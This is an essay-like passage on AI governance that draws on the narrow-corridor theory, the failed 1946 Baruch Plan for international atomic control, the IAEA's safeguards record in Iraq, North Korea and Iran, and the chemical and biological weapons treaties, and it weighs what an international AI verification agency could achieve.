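If both a strong government and a weak one are dangerous, a country needs a way to strengthen its government safely. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers a theory of how countries have managed this. A state that is too weak, which they call an absent Leviathan, cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. A state that is too strong for society to restrain becomes a despotic Leviathan. Liberty survives in the corridor between them, where citizens demand more from the state and become better at resisting it.

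The process is rarely peaceful or planned. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an AI model to score countries on the power of their state and of their civil society. The model's output for Britain between 1829 and 1838 lists the growth of industrial towns, newspapers and political unions as forces that strengthened society. The state was growing too, and the two fought over reform, but neither overwhelmed the other.

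*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Justin Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the theory to AI. (Justin Bullock is not the Charlie Bullock associated with radical optionality.) The paper explains that the corridor is narrow because the state and society both constantly try to gain power, and because new technology can upset the balance between them. For example, industrial work made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted in the early twentieth century with social security and formal collective bargaining.

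AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone in real time, and to replace the judgement of many officials with a central system that a few people control. But if companies, citizens and criminals adopted it faster than the government did, the state could become unable to enforce the law or protect elections. Bullock and colleagues therefore want governments to become more capable, but they also want citizens to have stronger privacy technology, human officials to keep a role in important decisions, and elected bodies to supervise the government's AI systems. Forethought suggests more specific measures, such as detailed logs of government AI use, and auditors who work for Congress and can inspect national security systems.

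On this view, whether a new AI agency is safe depends on whether courts, legislatures and the press can keep up with it. This test is useful but vague, because nobody can measure exactly how a country's state power compares with the checks on it, or how much more power would upset the balance. There is also a deeper problem if *Gradual Disempowerment* is right that citizens have been able to push back partly because the state needed them. If the state stops needing them, a legal right to object may protect them much less than it did in nineteenth-century Britain.

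### What would replace public regulation

Many who want less public regulation would replace it with something else, such as legal liability. Bullock describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for strict liability, under which AI companies would pay for certain harms even when they had not been careless. Companies would have to carry insurance, and courts could award punitive damages on top of compensation. Each company could then decide for itself how to be safe, and would have a financial reason to get it right. This suits ordinary accidents well but is less convincing for a catastrophe, since no company or insurer could pay for the damage. Weil would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. Judges and juries would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster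 that had not happened, which is no easier for them than for a regulator.

Another option is competition between private regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in which the government certifies private bodies to regulate AI companies, and those bodies compete to do it well. Ball has a similar plan that would give participating companies some protection from lawsuits. In American policy debates, a private auditor of this kind is often called an independent verification organization. Private bodies can pay higher salaries than a government and update their rules faster. But they need customers, and a company may prefer the most lenient regulator. To prevent that, the government needs its own experts, who can recognise poor work, and the power to withdraw a certificate.

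Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should build resilience to misuse and accidents instead of relying on control over who can build powerful models. For instance, defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws, and public health agencies can get better at stopping outbreaks. Unlike a national licence, these defences work against foreign models and ones that anybody can download. They also avoid concentrating AI in a few hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a danger in itself. But resilience costs public money. It works best against threats that people already know how to resist, and it would do little against a head of state with a loyal robot army.

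All of these substitutes still need government. Liability relies on courts, private regulators need a certifier, and resilience needs agencies for health and cybersecurity. But the substitutes reduce the number of decisions that any one official can make about AI, which is what many limiters are trying to achieve.

### All oversight or central oversight

Opposition to all oversight is less common than it seems from the debate. Thierer's principle comes closest, but even Thierer would enforce existing law. Londono accepts light rules, and Ball accepts a transparency law. They disagree with Winter and Bullock mostly about how much power to create and when, and the two sides could agree on a fair amount of information-gathering.

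Someone can oppose central oversight and still want more oversight overall. Forethought, for example, would have legislatures, auditors and several competing AI suppliers check one another, and it worries about any arrangement in which a single person or office controls the best systems. The US government rejects global governance of AI but runs its own testing office.

The two kinds of opposition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same law. A federal statute that overrode state AI laws and put little in their place would appeal to someone who wanted fewer rules. Someone who feared concentrated power would oppose it, because it would remove up to fifty independent checks and leave any remaining oversight to the federal government.

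## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945–1949

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. This oversight would have been far more centralised than that under any federal AI statute. The Soviet Union refused, the talks at the United Nations failed, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads between them. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about AI because it is a rare case of officials considering giving up their country's monopoly on a powerful technology.

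### From the scientists' warnings to a plan

Some scientists foresaw the risk of a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before a race began. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

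Little came of these warnings until the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most officials had not known that the bomb existed, and the few who did were occupied with the war. In December Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. US Secretary of State James Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position, and the committee turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others the physics and wrote much of the text. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

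### Why inspection alone seemed too weak

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started with, which was to ban atomic bombs, let each country develop atomic power, and send inspectors to check for cheating. Their main objection was political. As long as rival countries were developing a technology they could easily convert to military use, they would fear one another too much for any inspectorate to cope. The technical overlap between peaceful and military work made this worse. Most of the steps are the same, so an inspector at a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the product.

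The inspectors would also need to be numerous and very good. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 of them to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such tedious work. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Their hosts would resent foreigners prying into industrial secrets. A country that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself.

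### Ownership from the mine onward

Barnard and colleagues proposed moving the dangerous work from individual countries to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, operate small research reactors and generate some atomic power, under licence and with light inspection.

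This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to trace where its ore went, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. Other governments could then have responded long before there was a bomb. The Authority would still have had to search for secret mines, but its staff would have understood the technology because they were developing it. The plan would have combined the expertise and authority that are now mostly separate in American and Chinese institutions for AI.

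The consultants also wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones. They admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country. Spreading the plants could have left several countries much closer to a bomb than before. That June, the American government estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to make one, but a country that seized a working plant might need only twelve months.

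The plan's consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding a different isotope, which would make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable for power. They acknowledged that a country could reverse the process with a large effort, but still relied on denaturing to decide which reactors were safe. Less than two weeks after the plan was published, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had already gathered a group of scientists to reconsider how much safety it offered, according to a State Department press release (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that effective denaturing never materialised.

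The consultants also believed that rich uranium ore occurred in relatively few places. By the 1950s, such ore had proved more abundant, and controlling all the mines was no longer workable (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took on the more limited job of overseeing plants that others owned.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

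President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he changed the plan. His speech launching it on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), kept the Authority but demanded swift and certain punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto punishment, so he proposed removing the veto in atomic matters. The plan also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

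Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, which only the United States had at the time.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
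| Checking | Mostly a by-product of running the industry | The same, with guaranteed access for inspectors | A committee under the Security Council |
| Punishment | Left open | Fixed in advance, swift and certain | Each country's own law |
| Veto | No change proposed | None in atomic matters | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, date left open | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

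The argument over the veto took up much of the negotiation, although it was probably the least important issue. Acheson and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto because the United States and its allies dominated the Council.

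The two sides disagreed more deeply about punishment and inspection. Gromyko complained in July that others had misread the Soviet plan as relying only on national penalties. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he wanted the Security Council to impose sanctions if necessary, and thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that mattered most, could each have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

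Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* slightly overstates the deadlock when it describes a debate in which neither side moved for six months. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested to Stalin that the Soviet proposal should include an international control body, according to a cable in the Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. But the Security Council would have created this body, so the dispute over the veto remained.

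On 31 December the UN commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, because no plan could work without the Soviet Union. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, attributes the Soviet abstention to the lack of a ban on the bomb. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that the commission's report did include a ban, but only as part of a larger treaty on control. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the ban or the controls should come first, and they still disagreed in 1948, when the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

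### Fragile support, secrecy and public opinion

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea of international control got as far as it did. They attribute this to the recent war, the visible effects of the bomb and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for control. But many supporters had other aims. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Others expected the talks to fail and wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union. Historians doubt that Baruch was ever strongly committed, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. Even sincere supporters eventually gave up. In 1947 Oppenheimer asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

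Secrecy made it hard for officials to judge what they would be giving up. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. This estimate relied on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium, so hardly anyone could question it. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough uranium, but information-sharing rules kept them from making their case.

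The same rules hid how weak the American arsenal was. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, counting reserves. At the end of 1946 the United States had about seven. Truman himself was shocked when Lilienthal told him the number in 1947. Officials were therefore reluctant to trade away a monopoly that rested on fewer bombs, and would end sooner, than they believed.

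The American public had mixed views on international control. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, yet 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Answers also depended heavily on how a question was worded. A month later 67 percent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council. In February 1946 news of Soviet spies, which Groves may have leaked himself, turned many people against cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the public can strongly support international control, but that it is poorly informed and officials can manipulate it.

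### Soviet aims, American terms or an unbridgeable conflict

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb more than an agreement. After Hiroshima he committed his country to building one. He seemed not to fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The documents in the Digital Archive are consistent with this but less conclusive. They show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, though the two did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The United States never made a better offer, so this evidence does not show how Stalin would have responded to one.

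The American terms were hard for the Soviet Union to accept. It would have had to reveal its uranium and factories early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and could go on making more. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, both secrets, and the Americans wanted to see them before deciding whether to play. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement."

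Baruch does not deserve all the blame. The Acheson–Lilienthal report would also have put control of raw materials first and dealt with the bombs later. Summerscales contrasts the report's trust-based approach with Baruch's stress on enforcement, but the consultants had proposed international ownership because they did not want to rely on any government's word. The Soviet terms were no fairer, since the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

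Better drafting could not have removed the conflict over inspection, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. The Soviet fear of attack was reasonable at a time when several American generals favoured attacking the country before it could build atomic weapons, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten it with war. The United States, meanwhile, had sent most of its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to deter a much larger Soviet army in Europe.

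These explanations are compatible. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had more than enough causes of failure, and the underlying conflict explains much of why each side offered such poor terms. They think only something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power, could have changed the result. Their evidence is much better for American decisions than for Soviet ones, and a single case cannot show which cause was decisive. But if they are right, the episode gives only limited support to those who want governments to prepare early for AI. The Americans did start late, and their plan appeared a month after the spy scandal, but a better plan in 1945 would probably have failed too.

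### What carries over to AI

Like atomic energy, AI is useful and dangerous, rival states want it, and governments depend on experts to understand it. If a treaty took effect in stages, states would again have to agree on who reveals what first. Inspection could also pose a similar problem, because an inspector who examined a frontier model closely enough to reassure a rival might learn how to copy it.

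The 1946 plan depended on a scarce material and a workable line between safe and dangerous activities. Advanced chips could serve as the scarce material in an AI treaty, though better algorithms may reduce the number a developer needs, much as new discoveries of ore made uranium less scarce. The line is harder to draw for AI, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, whereas a laboratory using radioactive tracers cannot make a bomb with them.

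Ownership would also be far more disruptive for AI than it would have been for atomic energy. In the 1940s governments controlled and paid for nearly all atomic work, and there was no atomic power industry to take over. Private companies build frontier AI and already sell it around the world. AI has also caused no disaster comparable to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which made people in 1945 willing to consider proposals that would normally have seemed absurd.

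The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. Bush and Conant had been roughly right about how long the monopoly would last, and Groves was wrong by about sixteen years. No country has a comparable monopoly on advanced AI, since both American and Chinese companies build capable models. A smaller lead could make a fair exchange easier to find, as Zaidi and Dafoe think a nuclear balance would have done. It could also make cheating more tempting, because a short burst of secret progress might be enough to overtake a rival. The reward for staying ahead may also be greater in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a state's power.

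## The International Atomic Energy Agency and inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants owned by countries and companies to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. This is roughly the arrangement that the American consultants of 1946 rejected as too weak. The agency has done this work for more than sixty years, long enough to show which of their doubts were justified. It is one of the models people cite most often when proposing an international body for AI.

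### Help in return for inspection

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, a more modest idea than the Baruch Plan. Countries would get help with reactors, fuel and medical treatments, and would let inspectors check that they were not using the help to make weapons. Countries with nuclear technology could share it with less fear of arming the recipients, who would gain technology that few of them could have developed alone.

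The agency opened in Vienna in 1957 with little power. Under its Statute, it could inspect only what it had helped to supply or what governments asked it to inspect. It also had to respect their sovereign rights and keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The Statute retained a trace of the 1946 plan by letting members deposit nuclear material with the agency, which had to spread its stores around the world. But deposits were voluntary, and members mostly preferred to deal with one another directly. The agency's premises were also makeshift. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, repeats a legend that the first laboratories were in a hotel's basement kitchen and that staff reached the safeguards department through the laundry room.

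The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. These states promise never to acquire such weapons and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produce themselves. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

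Inspection duties are unequal across countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, inspectors see only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, inspectors check only specified items.

### Safeguards step by step

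Safeguards work much like a financial audit, with kilograms in place of money.

1. **Declaration.** A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of each plant. For a new plant, it should send the first details as soon as it decides to build.
2. **Accounts.** The operator of each plant records all the material that enters, leaves or changes form, and regularly measures what is actually there.
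3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material between their visits.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the records with the material by counting items, measuring them and taking samples. They also look for tricks, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material that the operator has borrowed from another plant for the day.
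5. **Report.** The agency decides whether the evidence supports the government's declaration, and tells its member states if it does not.

The accounts rest on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds only 397 kg, the missing 3 kg may just reflect imprecise measurements or material stuck in the pipes. The uncertainty grows with the size of the plant. If a plant processed 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1 percent, its accounts could be off by 80 kg. Accounts alone would therefore be weak evidence that no plutonium had been diverted from a large plant, and the seals and cameras partly make up for this.

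The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises this share.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components |
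|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that a country has already built and tested everything else it needs. They also determine how often inspectors visit. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

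Critics think the quantities are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces an estimate that a moderately skilled country could make a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, from 3.5 kg of plutonium. The US Energy Department uses a figure of 4 kg. But Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that halving the agency's figure for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections. Governments would have to pay for these, so the threshold depends partly on money.

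The agency is short of money. It has about 2,500 staff, many of whom work on medicine, farming or reactor safety rather than inspection. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Member states kept the total at its 2025 level, which is a 3.8 percent cut after inflation. The draft budget for 2027 has the same effect, as the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, complained. Some members also pay late, which the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* blames for repeated cash shortages. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other places in 2024, and the planned expansion of nuclear power would add to this work.

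If inspectors find a breach, they tell the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states vote on whether the country has failed to comply. If they find that it has, the Board calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes this.

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, examined eight cases from 1991 onwards and found that none followed the process set out in the Statute. Governments on the Board have allies and interests of their own, so every case became politically controversial. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay approves, because this leaves the verdict to governments and protects the staff's reputation for neutrality.

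### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared without finding a serious problem. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a research centre the inspectors had been visiting for years.

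The 1946 consultants had predicted that inspectors would miss a factory that used an unfamiliar method. Iraq's case was more embarrassing because one of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. The inspectors missed it mainly because their job was to check that Iraq's declaration was correct, and they did little to check that it was complete.

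In 1993 the agency began a programme to correct this. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, which it set out in 1997 in a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts the protocol must also report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take samples of dust that may contain traces of secret work. If they find nothing suspicious, the agency can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. By 2026 it had reached this conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63 that had adopted the protocol, according to the European Union.

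This was an improvement, but each country decides whether to adopt the protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea gave the agency its first declaration in 1992. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two sites where they suspected it had hidden the waste. North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

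The United States negotiated a deal in 1994 that kept North Korea in the treaty and froze its plutonium production, but the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its final withdrawal in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, and its weapons programme was still under way in September 2025, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025).

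The inspections of North Korea were a technical success. They detected the discrepancy within months and gave other governments more than a decade's warning. But those governments never found an offer or a threat that would stop North Korea for good. The case also exposed a weakness in the treaty, which allows a country to build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave.

### Iran up to late 2026

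Iran also ran a secret programme, which *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) dates to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, inspectors confirmed breaches, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

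Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in November 2024, but Iran's cooperation was poor. NonPro Archive (2025), summarising one of the agency's reports, describes how Iran had cleaned up suspect sites, excluded experienced inspectors and refused to provide early designs of new plants. In June 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had accumulated over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that the IAEA could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in.

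Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At 60 percent, that stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to the uranium.

By November 2025, the IAEA had resumed inspections at many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and access then shrank. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors had not entered the bombed sites for 17 months, although they should normally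 check highly enriched uranium every month. They have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and still do not know exactly where it is. Iran told them about the plant in June 2025, and they were due to visit it on the day the bombing started.

Iran blames the attackers, and its ambassador told the Board that holding Iran responsible would confuse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran says normal inspections cannot resume while the US president is threatening its nuclear sites, and it worries that others will misuse what inspectors learn. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in 1946. Grossi replies that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), and the agency insists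 that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.

Iran's fear is reasonable, since two nuclear-armed countries bombed it while it was under inspection. But Iran had been obstructing inspectors long before it was bombed. The attacks wrecked its known enrichment plants, but they also hurt the attackers by ending the regular checks that had shown how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was.

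### Where the agency's power ends

The agency can request access, take measurements and report its conclusions, but it cannot force its way into a building, punish a government or stop one from leaving the treaty. In Iraq it got full access only after a war. In North Korea and Iran, other governments had to decide whether to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack, and their decisions changed when their leaders did. A larger budget would allow more frequent inspections, but it would not have kept North Korea in the treaty or the United States in the Iran deal.

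Even so, the wider record is fairly good. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while in 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975. The agency does not deserve all the credit, because many countries never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection. But inspection makes it easier to stay out of an arms race, because a country can see that its neighbours are staying out too.

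### Agreement about the danger

Many researchers have considered whether a similar agency could oversee AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA comes up often, but most of those analyses also stress how different the two technologies are.

One difference is that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Wasil argues that the atomic bombings of 1945 made the nuclear danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. This is a serious obstacle, but agreement can develop over time, as it did before the NPT, which came 23 years after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other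 countries from getting the bomb. It is not clear that governments will have as much time to reach agreement on AI.

Countries also joined the IAEA for the benefits, and they could do so even if they disagreed about the danger. A similar bargain would be harder to offer for AI. Few countries could have built a reactor in 1957 without foreign help, but people in most countries can already pay to use a leading AI model or download a somewhat weaker one. Advanced chips would be a better inducement than access to models, because few companies can make the chips.

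### Software and the case for counting chips

Nuclear material accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store has 8 kg less. An AI model is a set of files, and a thief can copy them without changing the originals, so an audit of the files would not reveal the theft.

The usual reply is to count the advanced chips that train the models, since they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Governments could declare their data centres, and inspectors could count the chips and check how companies use them. Mauricio Baker, whom Hatz also discusses, argues that this could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, if governments develop the methods in advance.

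That seems plausible for large, declared data centres, but several problems remain:

- **Hidden chips.** Uranium and plutonium are radioactive and can leave traces in dust. Chips do neither, so inspectors would find it harder to detect a secret data centre. If they visited only declared ones, they would repeat the mistake they made in Iraq.
- **Purpose.** The fuel at Bushehr contains 4.5 percent uranium-235, as a power plant needs, while uranium at 60 percent is a short step from weapons grade. A chip reveals much less about what its owner intends, because the same chip can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors would have to examine the computing work itself, which companies and governments want to keep secret.
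- **A moving threshold.** The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. If better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips a developer needs, an AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting more places. The IAEA has had trouble paying for its existing limits.
- **Finished models.** Using a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, or a spy steals one, counting chips will do little to contain it.

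Monthly inspections make sense for highly enriched uranium because a country would need days or weeks to turn it into parts for a bomb, and longer to assemble a weapon. Inspections at that interval could also detect an AI training run that lasted for months. But someone who stole a finished model could start using it almost at once, possibly before the next inspection.

### The agency's record as a warning

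The IAEA's difficulties with enforcement would probably recur with AI. If a government refused to admit inspectors to a data centre, other governments would have much the same choices they have had over Iran. Wasil accepts this but argues that an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. By that standard, the Iran deal was too brief, since the United States left after two years. The NPT has lasted much longer, even though a few countries have broken its rules or left.

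Companies run nuclear plants, but under the NPT governments are responsible for the nuclear material on their territory, whoever owns it. An AI treaty could make governments responsible for data centres in the same way. Some researchers also doubt the comparison because private companies build most frontier AI, but this is less of a problem than it seems, given how the NPT handles private ownership.

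A more awkward difference is that an AI agency would need to inspect the United States and China, where companies are building the most capable models. The IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers open only the facilities they choose. An AI agency with the same exemptions could inspect very little in either country. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, may be a better precedent, because each side let the other inspect some of its missile bases. But the inspectors were looking for large missiles that both sides had agreed to limit, and the last of these treaties expired in February 2026.

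## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons have no privileged group like the five nuclear powers. Every member, including the United States, Russia and China, must give up the weapons completely. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to check that members comply. Comparing the two is a rough test of what inspectors add, though biological and chemical weapons also differ in other ways that matter.

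### A ban that nobody could check

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which his advisers thought added little for a country with nuclear weapons. Talks on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons had stalled, largely because the Soviet Union opposed inspection. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. The negotiators accepted a ban without inspection partly because they doubted that armies would want such weapons. A member of the treaty that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. Only Russia has used this procedure. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

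The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but they could not send anyone to look, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The size of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Russia then let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included its main military laboratories.

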